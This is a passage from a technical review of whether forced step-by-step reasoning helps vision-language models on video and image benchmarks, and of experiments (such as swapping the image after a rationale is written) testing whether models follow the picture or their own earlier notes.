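The experiment covers one model family and one wording of each prompt. Wording can matter as much as the effects under study. Zhuang and colleagues tried three layouts of the same multiple-choice questions on four text-only models, each at two levels of precision, and accuracy varied by 2 to 10 points. They used only 50 questions, so some of that variation is chance. A forced prompt that asked for two steps, or didn't require a frame citation for each step, might have given a different result on Video-MME.

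Only the 32B model had its weights compressed to 4 bits, so the effect of model size can't be separated from that of numerical precision. Zhuang and colleagues tested the same compression format on text models and found that accuracy changed by at most 3.2 points, which their sample was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. But compression can affect some kinds of output more than others. Using a different 4-bit method on Qwen3-14B, Verma found that accuracy fell by 3.0 points on programming problems and 0.7 on general knowledge but rose by 0.6 on maths. The pattern didn't recur in a second model. If compression affects long rationales and single-letter answers differently, it could change the gap between the two prompts as well as the overall score. Running the 32B model at 16 bits would show whether it does.

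The models also received only video frames. Fan and colleagues had subtitles for 61 of the 32B model's questions. Adding them to the prompt produced three more correct answers with direct answering and three more with forced reasoning, so forced reasoning still trailed by four. The researchers treat this result as purely descriptive because so few questions had subtitles.

Finally, the scores come from an unofficial letter extractor. Both this extractor and Video-MME's official evaluation use regular expressions, which match patterns in text, but Fu and colleagues pair the official evaluation with a standard prompt that asks for the letter alone. Forced responses are longer and less predictable, so two reasonable extractors can disagree about them even if they agree on every direct answer. Fan and colleagues say the most important remaining check is a question-by-question comparison with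 the official evaluator.

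## Do other video models and benchmarks show the same?

Two other groups found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B was less accurate on Video-MME when forced to reason. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 54.7% in *When Thinking Drifts* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) and from 55.5% to 52.8% in *Rethinking Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Videos* (Zhong, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Fan and colleagues measured a drop of 5.8 or 7.3 points for this model, depending on the scorer.

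The three forced prompts have little in common. Fan and colleagues required numbered steps with frame citations. Luo and colleagues asked the model to think like "a human pondering deeply", with expressions such as "wait" and "Hmm". Zhong and colleagues asked for a short rationale. The loss on Video-MME therefore doesn't seem to come from the wording of one particular prompt.

Absolute scores aren't comparable across studies, partly because the number of frames affects them, so the useful figure is the difference between the two prompts within one study. When answering directly, the same model scored 55.5% with up to 16 frames in Zhong and colleagues' tests and 66.0% with up to 256 frames in *VideoAuto-R1* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026).

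### Prompting alone on ten benchmarks

Luo and colleagues compared direct and forced prompts on ten benchmarks, with two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and OpenAI's GPT-4o. None of the three had extra training for this kind of reasoning. The table shows the forced score minus the direct score, in points:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | 20 short tasks, mostly on actions and motion | −5.4 | −3.8 | +2.2 |
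| Video-MME | General understanding | −2.7 | −4.5 | −1.7 |
| VideoMMMU | Knowledge from lecture videos | −7.9 | +0.5 | +8.3 |
| MMVU | Expert knowledge | −5.9 | −3.7 | +3.4 |
| VideoHallucer | Resistance to invented content | −4.4 | −7.7 | +1.6 |
| EventHallusion | Resistance to invented events | −5.0 | +2.8 | −0.3 |
| VSI-Bench | Layout of indoor spaces | −4.7 | −0.9 | +17.5 |
| TempCompass | Timing and order | −7.5 | −2.4 | +1.5 |
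| TVBench | Timing and order | +2.0 | −2.3 | +5.8 |
| Vinoground (group score) | Timing and order | −0.2 | −2.0 | −0.2 |

The average change is −4.2 points for the 3B model, −2.4 for the 7B model and +3.8 for GPT-4o. VSI-Bench accounts for almost half of GPT-4o's average gain. That result looks unusual because GPT-4o's direct score there was 27.8%, below both the 7B model's 32.3% and the 34.0% that other researchers list for GPT-4o on the same benchmark. Without VSI-Bench, GPT-4o's average gain is 2.3 points.

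Video-MME is the only benchmark on which all three models lost more than a fraction of a point. On Video-MME alone, forced reasoning would seem to hurt GPT-4o, although it helped on seven of the ten benchmarks.

Even GPT-4o's gains are net of losses. Luo and colleagues found that it answered a considerable share of questions correctly only when prompted to answer directly, a pattern also seen in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

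Luo and colleagues also drew 20 forced responses to each question and took the most common answer. Voting raised accuracy for all the models in most settings, which suggests that a single rationale often leads to an answer that differs from the most common one. But voting requires 20 rationales instead of one. It can also reduce random errors in direct answers, so a fair comparison would use 20 votes for both prompts.

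### Where prompting helped

*Chain-of-Frames* (Ghazanfari, Croce et al., 2025) found gains from prompting two smaller models to point out the key frames and reason from them to the answer. InternVL2.5-4B improved by 0.7 to 4.9 points on four of five benchmarks and lost 0.2 points on Video-MME.

InternVL3-8B gained 4.2 points on Video-MME, the opposite of the Qwen2.5-VL result. The gain grew with video length, from 2.3 points on short videos to 3.6 on medium and 6.9 on long ones. Each group has 900 questions, so the gain on long videos is about 62 more correct answers. With the same prompt, the model lost 19.3 points on VidHal, which tests whether models invent events. A third model, Phi-3.5-Vision, lost points on all five benchmarks, including 11.2 on Video-MME.

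Some of the average gains come from a narrow set of questions. InternVL2.5-4B's score on MVBench rose from 70.8% to 71.5%, but its score on one task, telling similar actions apart, rose from 46.0% to 60.5%. Across the other 17 tasks that Ghazanfari and colleagues list, the average change was slightly negative. The model also gained 4.9 points on EventHallusion, but its score rose 29 points on one of the benchmark's three parts and fell 3.6 and 10.8 points on the others.

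The InternVL models may suit this prompt because their input has a text label, such as "Frame-1", before each frame, and Qwen2.5-VL's doesn't. But labels alone can't be enough, since Phi-3.5-Vision also receives numbered images and did worse. Model size doesn't explain the difference either, because Phi-3.5-Vision and InternVL2.5-4B both have about 4 billion parameters.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) report a larger gain in *VideoAds for Fast-Paced Video Understanding*. They chose 100 hard questions about advertisements and, for each, wrote the reasoning steps by hand as smaller questions, which the models answered first. For a question about the likely year of a war, the smaller questions were which national flags appear, what the war is called and when it happened. GPT-4o rose from 61% to 70%, and Qwen2.5-VL also improved.

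The human-written steps tell the model what to look for, while the ordinary forced prompt leaves it to find its own plan. This experiment therefore tests the value of a good plan as well as of writing before answering. The sample is also small. McNemar's test would give p = 0.004 if GPT-4o gained nine answers and lost none, but about 0.15 if it gained 20 and lost 11.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models generally benefit more from the steps, but LLaVA-Video-72B and LLaVA-NeXT-32B did worse with them, as did LongVA-7B. The ability to follow a long, multi-part exchange may matter more than size.

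### Models trained to reason

A model that has never practised long rationales might be bad at using them. Liu and colleagues therefore tested three models that other groups had built from Qwen2.5-VL by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes several responses to each question, and the training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Liu and colleagues ran each model in both modes on the same inputs and used its default reasoning prompt for the forced runs. The table shows forced minus direct:

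| Model | Video-MME | LongVideoBench | MMVU | VideoMMMU | Charades-STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-R1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +1.0 | −7.1 |
| Time-R1 | −2.1 | −1.7 | −0.4 | +1.1 | +2.2 |
| VideoChat-R1 | −1.8 | −1.9 | −0.2 | +3.4 | +1.4 |

The first four columns show accuracy. In Charades-STA, the model predicts when an event occurs, and its score is the average overlap between the predicted and true time spans.

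None of the Video-MME drops is decisive, since all are smaller than the roughly 2.4 points that a test on the full benchmark could reliably detect. The three models also share a base model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models. The results do rule out a large benefit from forced responses on Video-MME, even though these averaged 126 to 386 tokens, compared with 4 to 18 for direct responses.

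The mixed results on Charades-STA partly reflect each model's training. Time-R1 was trained to locate events, and reasoning improved its score. Video-R1 scored 42.0 when it answered directly, below the original Qwen2.5-VL's 52.9, and reasoning lowered its score to 34.9.

### Answer, think, answer again

Since most questions gained nothing from a rationale, Liu and colleagues built VideoAuto-R1, a model that writes one only when its first answer is uncertain. During training, the model gives a short answer, writes a rationale, and then gives a second answer that confirms or corrects the first. Training rewards both answers, with slightly more weight on the second (1.1 against 0.9). The model may also write "Let's analyze the problem step by step" instead of a first answer, and it receives a bonus of 0.3 if its second answer is then correct.

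When the model is in use, a program computes its confidence in the first answer from the probabilities of the L tokens in it:

confidence = exp[(1/L) × Σ log p(token)].

If the confidence is at least 0.97, the program stops there. Otherwise, the model writes its rationale and second answer. For a single-letter answer, the confidence is the probability the model gave that letter.

The version built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B went on to reason on 25% of MVBench questions and 51% of VideoMMMU questions, and the version built on Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 31% and 53%. The higher shares on VideoMMMU fit the idea that lecture problems need more reasoning, but the rule measures only uncertainty. On Video-MME, the Qwen2.5-VL-7B version reasoned on 40% of questions with no gain in overall accuracy.

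Liu and colleagues also let this version write both answers to every question. The second answers were more accurate than the first by 4.1 points on VideoMMMU but by only 0.1 on MVBench, and both scored 67.3% on Video-MME. On the near-identical video pairs collected by Krojer and colleagues, the gain was 0.8 points. Part of the VideoMMMU gain may come from questions the model first declined to answer, because a first answer containing only the stock sentence can't be correct.

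The gain on VideoMMMU disappeared in a different version, which Liu and colleagues trained to choose between the two modes. This version scored 54.8% when it always reasoned and 55.4% when it never did. On the paired videos, reasoning raised its score by 2.8 points. The benefit on a given benchmark therefore depends on how the model learned to reason as well as on the questions.

### Is it the training or the rationale?

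Researchers often compare a reasoning-trained model that writes a rationale with the original model answering directly, so the two differ both in training and in whether they write a rationale. In such a comparison, Video-R1 beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B by an average of 1.2 points on Zhong and colleagues' nine benchmarks. But when Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves by reinforcement learning and had it answer directly, it beat the original by 2.1 points, so training can raise accuracy even when the model writes no rationale.

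Comparing the two modes before and after training separates these effects. The table shows the score with a short rationale minus the direct score in Zhong and colleagues' tests, and adds the newer Qwen3-VL-8B without extra training:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted only | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after reinforcement learning | Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | −2.7 | −1.5 | −2.8 |
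| MVBench | −8.0 | +1.2 | −3.3 |
| MLVU | −8.1 | +0.7 | −5.5 |
| LVBench | −2.0 | −0.9 | −3.1 |
| LongVideoBench | −5.0 | +0.1 | −3.5 |
| EgoSchema | +0.8 | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| Video-Holmes | −3.6 | +1.4 | −3.3 |
| Video-TT | −3.8 | +1.6 | −4.9 |
| MMVU | −8.2 | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Average | −4.5 | +0.1 | −2.9 |

After reinforcement learning, writing a rationale no longer lowered scores, but it raised them very little on average. It helped slightly on both benchmarks that test complex events (Video-Holmes and Video-TT), the one that tests expert knowledge (MMVU), and three others.

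Liu and colleagues' own training runs fit this pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning on the same data with and without rationales, then tested each version the way it was trained. The version with rationales scored higher by 0.1 points on Video-MME, 1.1 on MMVU and 2.0 on VideoMMMU. But a third version, trained to reproduce the correct answers, scored 56.5% on VideoMMMU without writing any reasoning, compared with 56.4% for reinforcement learning with rationales.

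Differences of this size are unreliable because Liu and colleagues report each model's best result across several frame limits. Raising the limit from 128 to 256 frames lowered the original model's VideoMMMU score from 54.7% to 52.7%, a change as large as the apparent benefit of reasoning.

Training on written rationales produced a larger effect in *Chain-of-Frames*. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained two versions of InternVL2.5-4B on the same questions, one with answers alone and one with rationales as well. The forced prompt lowered the answer-only version's Video-MME accuracy from 55.4% to 54.5%, but raised the rationale-trained version's from 52.6% to 58.6%. Part of that six-point gap arose because rationale training made direct answering worse, but 58.6% is still 3.7 points above the original model's direct score.

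The same rationale training changed the effect of forced reasoning on EventHallusion from a 4.9-point gain to a 9.4-point loss.

Training a model to imitate rationales can also lower its general performance. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a set of rationales made for Video-R1, and its Video-MME score fell from 66.0% to 60.1%. Reinforcement learning afterwards raised it only to 61.7%.

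### Perception, counting and deduction

Reasoning helps most often with deduction that uses numbers and symbols. Liu and colleagues found that the questions their three reasoning-trained models got right only with a rationale were mostly maths and physics problems, such as derivations on a blackboard. In one VideoMMMU question, house sizes are spread uniformly between 1.5 and 4.5 thousand square feet, and the task is to find the probability that a house is below 3.5, given that it is below 4. VideoAuto-R1 first chose 0.75 with a confidence of 0.92, then calculated (2/3) ÷ (2.5/3) = 0.8 and corrected its answer.

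The question contains all the numbers in this problem, so a reader who knows some probability could solve it without the video. Better accuracy on VideoMMMU may therefore come partly from better reasoning about text, rather than from better use of the frames. The type of task is also not enough to predict a gain. On VideoMMMU, forced reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 8.3 points but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's by 7.9. Writing out intermediate steps can hurt a model that makes mistakes in those steps.

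On questions about a visible object, action or attribute, Liu and colleagues found that the rationale often described the video at length and then reached the same answer the model gave without one. Luo and colleagues found performance losses on those of MVBench's 20 tasks that require one quick judgement, such as recognising a change of scene. When VideoAuto-R1 had learned to answer first and was asked to locate an event, its first and second answers had the same average overlap with the true time spans on both benchmarks where Liu and colleagues compared them.

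The evidence on counting conflicts. Luo and colleagues found that forced reasoning helped with counting actions and object movements on MVBench. Ghazanfari and colleagues' results on the same tasks vary by model:

| Task | InternVL2.5-4B | InternVL3-8B | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting actions (MVBench) | −4.0 | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Counting moving objects (MVBench) | −2.0 | +3.0 | +0.5 |
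| Counting objects in a room (VSI-Bench) | +6.8 | −3.4 | 0.0 |

MVBench has 200 questions per task, so a change of 3 points is only six questions. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two prompts on still images, using 14 models without special reasoning training. Forced reasoning lowered scores for counting objects by 4.8 points on average. This result may not apply to counting repeated actions, where a written list could help the model keep track of events it has already counted.

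All three of Ghazanfari and colleagues' models improved on two VSI-Bench tasks, by 3.4 to 8.6 points for putting objects in order of appearance and by 1.5 to 16.2 points for judging relative direction. Both tasks require the model to combine several observations. Jin and colleagues found a similar benefit for questions about several still images, where forced reasoning added 4.9 points. The models tended to describe each image and then reason from the descriptions. Of the still-image tasks Jin and colleagues report, maths again gained the most, at 6.1 points.

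Question format may also matter. *Towards Video Thinking Test* (2025) reports that reasoning helped more on open-ended questions than on multiple choice. Nearly all the comparisons above use multiple choice, where a model can eliminate options without writing anything, so they may understate how much a rationale helps with free-form answers.

### Newer models with a thinking mode

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 from early 2025. Their results show how forced reasoning affected models of that generation, including those in the swap experiment, but are a poor guide to current systems. Many newer models have a trained thinking mode, so users no longer have to ask for a rationale in the prompt.

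*Video-MME-v2* (2026) tested several of these models with thinking on and off. Thinking raised Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's score by 3.8 points when the model was given only the frames, and by 5.8 when it also had subtitles. It lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 0.6 points without subtitles, and KimiVL-16B's by 3.3 points both with and without them.

A trained thinking mode can therefore help a recent, large model on general video questions, although the earlier Video-MME results gave little reason to expect this. But these three models differ in size, developer and training, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference produced the gain. Thinking didn't always help on harder questions either, since KimiVL-16B lost about 4 points on those that required the most reasoning.

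The larger gain with subtitles suggests that reasoning helps more when some of the evidence is already in words. *Video-MME-v2* gives the same explanation, describing subtitles as anchors for multi-step reasoning. The benchmark appeared in April 2026, before the current frontier models, so its results don't show whether those models still do better on some video questions without thinking.

How the evidence is spread through the video may also affect when reasoning is worthwhile. *EVAThink* (2026), a model that decides whether to reason, answered 200 questions twice, once with the original video and once with a clip cut closely around the evidence, with the same limit of 64 frames. It reasoned on 83% of the original videos but only 22% of the clips, although the questions and correct answers were the same. Sorting questions by type alone would miss this difference. However, these percentages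 measure only how often the model reasoned, and the overall accuracy reported for this test, 65.3%, doesn't show how many answers the extra reasoning corrected.

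## If the picture changes after the rationale is written, which does the model follow?

Long rationales often contain remarks such as "let me check the image again". If the model does check, it can catch an earlier misreading. If it only continues from its own text, longer reasoning gives an early mistake more chances to affect the answer. Researchers can distinguish these cases by changing the picture after the model has written its rationale.

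The video swap couldn't show whether the model follows the picture or the rationale when they conflict, because the model wrote a new rationale for the new video. A fixed-rationale swap keeps the rationale written for the old picture and changes only the picture, so the text supports one answer and the picture another. In the earlier notation, the video swap lets both p(R | V, Q) and p(A | R, V, Q) change, while the fixed-rationale swap holds R constant and tests only p(A | R, V, Q). The experiments of this kind described here use still images. The closest video studies change the reasoning text and leave the video as it is.

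### A new image with an old rationale

*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test under the name VisualSwap. It uses 800 pairs of similar images, 200 from each of four benchmarks that mostly cover maths and expert knowledge. Annotators edited each benchmark image with an image generator, changing a detail that decides the answer, such as the size of an angle or the colour of a cube. The question makes sense for both images but has a different answer for each. Five volunteers each compared 50 pairs and found the deciding difference every time.

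The model first sees the edited image and writes a rationale and an answer. Shi and colleagues then add a remark beginning "Wait, let me check the figure again" to the end of its text, replace the edited image with the original, and let the model continue. The software recomputes the whole sequence with the original image, so only the words of the rationale still carry information about the edited one.

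The experiment covered 15 open-weight models. Most come in both an instruct version and a thinking version, which writes long reasoning before it answers. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's score fell from 88.8% to 34.1%. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking lost 48.3 points, while the instruct model of the same size lost 17.9.

These drops are slightly too large. Shi and colleagues define the baseline as accuracy on the new image, but their baselines match the accuracies they report for the old one. The table uses the new image instead:

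| Qwen3-VL model | New image alone | New image, old rationale | New image, old rationale, user asks for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct | 67.5% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| 8B Thinking | 75.8% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| 32B Instruct | 79.5% | 61.8% | – |
| 32B Thinking | 81.8% | 36.6% | – |
| 235B Instruct | 82.8% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| 235B Thinking | 84.4% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

On this baseline, the largest thinking model lost 50.3 points, and the two 32B models lost 45.2 and 17.7.

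After the swap, the three Qwen3-VL thinking models in the table all scored 34% to 37%. The larger ones lost more accuracy than the 8B model, mainly because they started higher. Shi and colleagues conclude from these larger losses that scale doesn't help, but among the instruct models, the two larger sizes scored about 15 points above the 8B model after the swap.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

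When the models were given each image alone, accuracy on the two images differed by at most 6.3 points across all 15 models, so the new images were not too hard.

A long text does not prevent a model from using the image either. In the condition shown in the last column, Shi and colleagues closed the old rationale as a finished reply and added a user message asking the model to check the image again. The image and the old rationale were the same as before, but the 235B thinking model recovered to 85.4%, about its score on the new image alone. Parts of this change helped much less. An empty user message raised the model's score from 34.1% to 37.9%, and an official-looking notice of an image mismatch, placed inside the model's reasoning, raised it to 47.8%.

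Accuracy fell as the researchers kept more of the old rationale. On the geometry questions from the MathVerse benchmark, the 235B thinking model scored 96.5% with none of it, 58.5% with the first quarter, 39.0% with half and 22.5% with all of it. But a longer portion also contains more of the old observations, so this test can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

Because the added remark might have been unnatural, Shi and colleagues also swapped the image at the model's own "wait" where there was one. The models produced similar remarks themselves in 87% to 97% of responses, although the instruct models did so only with a system prompt that encouraged it. The thinking models scored about the same as before (35.2% for the 8B and 35.3% for the 235B), and the instruct models scored 8 to 12 points lower.

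A small change between similar images might also be easy to miss, so the researchers tried an unrelated replacement image. The 235B thinking model still detected the change in only 35.6% of cases, compared with 98.3% after a user's message.

### Which part of the rationale holds the answer in place?

Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the video swap, used the same image pairs to study 16 models in *Recompute or Reuse?*. They kept only the pairs where a model could answer correctly from each image alone. The models varied widely in how often they switched to the new image's answer. Gemma-4-31B, an instruction-tuned model, switched 88% of the time, while Qwen3-VL-32B switched 59% of the time in its instruct version and 32% in its thinking version.

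The researchers then removed from the old rationale the observations, quantities and deductions that supported the old answer. As a control, they removed an equal length of other text instead. On average, the share of answers that matched the new image was 43.8 points higher when they removed the evidence than when they removed the other text.

Removing only the stated final answer had little effect. To measure this, the researchers compared the average log-probability per token, ℓ, that the model gave to each answer:

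m = ℓ(new answer) − ℓ(old answer).

Removing the evidence raised m by 2.07, which multiplies the ratio of the two answers' per-token probabilities by e^2.07, or about 8. Removing the final answer raised m by only 0.07, a factor of about 1.08. The model seems to derive its answer again from the old observations rather than simply copying the old conclusion.

Replacing the promise to check with a neutral phrase changed the rates of new and old answers by at most 0.8 points in the four Qwen3-VL models tested.

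Even a model that switches to the new answer can still be influenced by the old rationale. The researchers took responses that had switched correctly, deleted the evidence for the new answer, and let the model continue. The model gave the old answer in 69% of cases, compared with 7% for matched responses that had never included the old rationale.

They also asked the question again while blocking the model's new text from drawing on the old rationale. Across five Qwen models, the share of old answers fell from 39.2% to 3.7%, but the share of correct new answers rose only from 35.3% to 53.6%. These models could answer all the questions from the new image alone, so blocking the old rationale did not fully restore their performance.

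### Is it reasonable to rely on earlier notes?

Images don't normally change while a model is answering, so a model that relies on what it has already written will usually save effort without losing accuracy. Similarly, someone who has measured an angle and written it down doesn't measure it again before every step. On this view, models fail on VisualSwap because it creates a situation that rarely occurs in use. Their recovery after a user's message is also consistent with this view, because a request to check suggests that something may be wrong.

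However, the same reliance on the rationale appears when the image stays the same. *Recompute or Reuse?* had four Qwen3-VL models retry questions they had gotten wrong on the original benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking corrected 52.0% of its mistakes when the faulty rationale was removed, but 25.6% when it was kept. Across the four models, keeping the rationale lowered the correction rate by 18 to 26 percentage points.

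In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested this by keeping the image the same and planting one false sentence about it at the start of a model's reasoning, such as the wrong colour for a bathroom wall. The model then continued from there. The test covered ten thinking models and 3,000 questions, divided equally between photographs, charts and images of written maths problems. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly both with no planted sentence and with a true one.

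| Image type | Correct after a neutral sentence | Correct after a false sentence | Answer implied by the false sentence | Correct after a false sentence, with text instead of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94.3% | 49.8% | 46.0% | 86% |
| Charts | 96.0% | 69.1% | 19.8% | 79% |
| Maths problems | 93.6% | 77.6% | 14.3% | 87% |

These are averages over the ten models, and the last column covers only questions that each model could answer in both forms. On photographs, accuracy after a false sentence ranged from 16.2% (ERNIE-4.5-VL) to 84.0% (Gemma-4-26B). Even on photograph questions that the models had answered with more than 99% confidence without the sentence, they were right only 47.5% of the time once it was added, so uncertainty about the image doesn't explain the errors.

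The text condition is the strongest evidence against the view that models are just sensibly relying on their notes. A model that generally relies on its notes should do so equally whether the contrary evidence is an image or a written description. On the photograph questions, however, accuracy was about 36 points higher with text than with an image. Part of this gain may come from wording, since a description that mentions black shorts contradicts a sentence about blue shorts more directly than a picture does. But the gain shows that many models can answer against their notes when the contrary evidence is easy to use.

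Whether a model follows the picture or a false claim also depends on the claim's source. Lyu and colleagues found that adding "Looking at the image" to the false sentence lowered InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy across the three image types from 61.1% to 43.8%. Moving the sentence from the model's own notes to the user's prompt had opposite effects on different models. On photographs, it raised Kimi-VL's accuracy from 17% to 64% but lowered Gemma-4-26B's from 84% to 37%.

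A more specific reminder helps somewhat. Adding "Let me check this condition against the image" after the false sentence raised accuracy on photographs by 2 to 15 points in all ten models. But the reminder also led to errors when the planted sentence was true. On charts, Kimi-VL kept only 77.6% of the answers it had previously got right. Training on examples that corrected false sentences worked better, raising InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy after a false sentence from 61.1% to 88.4%, compared with 69.6% for a control model trained on true sentences.

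Relying on notes may therefore be a good default, but these models often do so even when the notes are false and the evidence clearly contradicts them.

### When the model's own observations conflict

Planted sentences may differ from the mistakes that models make on their own. In *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied contradictions that four thinking models produced while answering questions about unchanged images. They called each passage describing the image a "look", even if the model attended no more to the image at that point. In 42% of responses, the model made at least two contradictory statements about the same object and withdrew neither.

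Later looks were no more accurate than earlier ones. Between consecutive looks, the relevant observation changed from right to wrong 4.2% of the time and from wrong to right 4.0%. When a wrong observation contradicted an earlier correct one, the final answer followed the wrong one in 68.9% of cases and the correct one in 24.6%.

This pattern alone doesn't show that order affects the answer, because the later observation might reflect an answer the model already favoured. Ma and colleagues therefore took one correct and one wrong observation from each rationale and added both to its end, in either order. Accuracy was 82.8% when the correct observation came last and 20.9% when the wrong one did. When an unrelated observation followed the correct one, accuracy was 89.4%, so the model could still use the earlier observation when nothing later contradicted it.

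They then added a sentence telling the model that the two observations disagreed, without revealing which was right. Accuracy rose from 20.9% to 66.6% when the wrong observation came last, and barely changed, from 82.8% to 81.8%, when the correct one did. The models could often resolve the conflict once a prompt drew attention to it.

These results help show where the failure in VisualSwap occurs. If a model wrote down what the new image showed, that observation would come last and probably determine the answer. More often, the model seems to write that it is checking the image and then repeat the old observation. In one example from Shi and colleagues, the rationale used an angle of 60°, the new image showed 50°, and the model wrote 60° again. Ma and colleagues found similar repetition without a swap: 91% of responses contained a later look that repeated an earlier observation, but only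 20% contained one that added information.

### Does the model stop attending to the image?

Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to the low weight, or attention, that the model gives to image tokens when it computes each new word. In one layer of the 235B thinking model, average attention to the image rose by 1.07 after the model wrote that it would check, and by 2.21 after a user asked it to.

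The difference looks smaller when we compare final attention levels. Attention rose from 1.35 to 2.41 in the first case and from 0.65 to 2.85 after the user's request, so the final level was only 18% higher in the second case. Across the four reported layers, it was 1% to 29% higher. Average attention alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why accuracy was 34.1% in one condition and 85.4% in the other, although an average over 100 words could hide differences in which parts of the image the model used.

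Shi and colleagues got better evidence by intervening directly. Doubling the attention weights on image tokens after the swap raised the 8B thinking model's score by 18.2 points, to 54.8%, and the 8B instruct model's by 7.9 points. The thinking model still scored 21 points lower than it did on the new image alone.

Lyu and colleagues got a different result from the same intervention. Doubling attention to the image, or using a method that adjusted it at each step, changed accuracy after a false sentence by between −2.7 and +4.7 points in the two models they tested. Models attended to the image almost as much when they adopted the false claim as when they rejected it. On photographs, they concentrated their attention on the object in question. MiMo-VL-7B gave that object 3.9 times as much attention per unit of area as the rest of the image when it adopted the claim, and 3.8 times as much when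 it rejected it.

The two studies used different models and tasks, and a planted opening sentence gives the model far less old text than a complete rationale does. Low attention to the picture may matter more after long reasoning. But the planted errors show that a model can attend to the right object and still fail to correct the text.

### The closest video experiments

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, planted errors in reasoning about 100 videos that averaged roughly eight seconds. They replaced an object, attribute or relation in one reasoning step with a false but plausible alternative. Five models then continued from the altered text while the video stayed the same.

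The models explicitly corrected the error in at most 7% of cases in any setting, and in most settings they carried it into their later reasoning more than 60% of the time. They sometimes reached the correct answer by ignoring the false statement without saying so. When the first step named the wrong object, Qwen2.5-VL-7B carried the error forward in 79% of cases, never explicitly corrected it, and answered only 28% of questions correctly. These rates may overstate how often ordinary mistakes spread, because Zhu and colleagues chose the false alternatives to which each model assigned the highest probability.

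Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to focus on visual details left its accuracy at 27%. A procedure that retrieved specific frames and added a summary of the corrected facts raised accuracy to 36% and the rate of explicit corrections to 31%. The accuracy gain is uncertain with only 100 questions, but the larger increase in explicit corrections suggests that retrieving the evidence again affects the model more than a reminder to look.

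*Reflect-R1* (2026) describes similar failures on long videos. Without new visual evidence, a model that reflects on its answer may repeat its first error or change a correct answer to a wrong one.

Ma and colleagues also tested their conflict warning on video. A text-only detector flagged contradictions in 34.7% of the rationales from two Qwen3-VL thinking models. Warning the models raised accuracy on those questions from 51.2% to 55.0%. On Video-MME as a whole, the gains were 1.1 and 0.9 points, not much more than the variation between runs. Some of the flagged contradictions may have been real changes in the video, because the detector was trained on descriptions of still scenes.

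### How both swap results can be true

The video swap changed most of the words in the rationale and most of the answers, whereas VisualSwap often left the answer unchanged. These results are compatible if the picture matters most while the model is describing it.

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested when Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the larger model in the video swap, uses the image. They asked it to reason step by step about the number of coloured objects in computer-generated scenes, then blocked its access to the image at different points. Blocking access after 32 tokens of the response lowered accuracy about two-thirds as much as blocking it from the start, and blocking it after 64 tokens lowered accuracy only a little. When the prompt already listed the colours in words, blocking the image did not lower accuracy overall. A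 similar list without the colours did not prevent the drop.

They also replaced the model's stored image data with data from another scene. The model's answers shifted towards the other scene's count, but the shift was smaller if the model had already written the colours it needed. They left the stored data for the question and earlier text unchanged, so it could still have contained some information from the old scene. VisualSwap recomputed that data too, and the old rationale still kept many answers from changing.

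A rationale can therefore depend on the input when the model writes it, and then determine the answer even after the input changes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the smaller model in the video swap, shows both effects. Its rationales changed with the video, but in VisualSwap, a rationale written for the old image reduced its accuracy on the new one from 49.5% to 29.4%. This is evidence that the rationale is partly faithful, but that it makes the answer worse when its content is wrong.

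It is less certain how strongly this applies to current video models. The effect varied greatly between models, and the video swap used instruct models with fairly short rationales, while VisualSwap found its largest losses in thinking models. Closed models are also hard to test because their interfaces don't let researchers insert text into their reasoning. Shi and colleagues could test Gemini 3 Flash only with a separate user message, and its accuracy was 86.1%, close to its normal 88.5%. The open models also did much better under that condition, so the result doesn't show whether Gemini would notice the change without being asked.

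## Why can a rationale that describes the video fail to help, and what repairs it?

If a model takes its answer from its rationale, one mistake in the rationale can make it miss a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. Luo and colleagues call this "visual thinking drift", where the model writes a visual detail that is false or out of date, then reasons soundly from it. In one of their examples, a hand bends a piece of paper. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly describes a hand holding bent paper, but adds that the hand seems about to straighten it, and chooses "straightening". This rationale depends on the video and is mostly true, but the detail that decides the answer is wrong.

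### Do mistakes accumulate?

Luo and colleagues explain drift partly with arithmetic. If each step is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the probability that all T steps are right is

(1 − e)^T ≈ 1 − Te, for small e.

Fan and colleagues' forced prompt requires at least five steps. With e = 0.05 and five steps, this is 0.95⁵ = 0.774, so about 77% of rationales would contain no mistake. With 20 steps, only 36% would. The approximation on the right gives 75% for five steps but zero for 20, so the failure rate is roughly proportional to length only when rationales are short.

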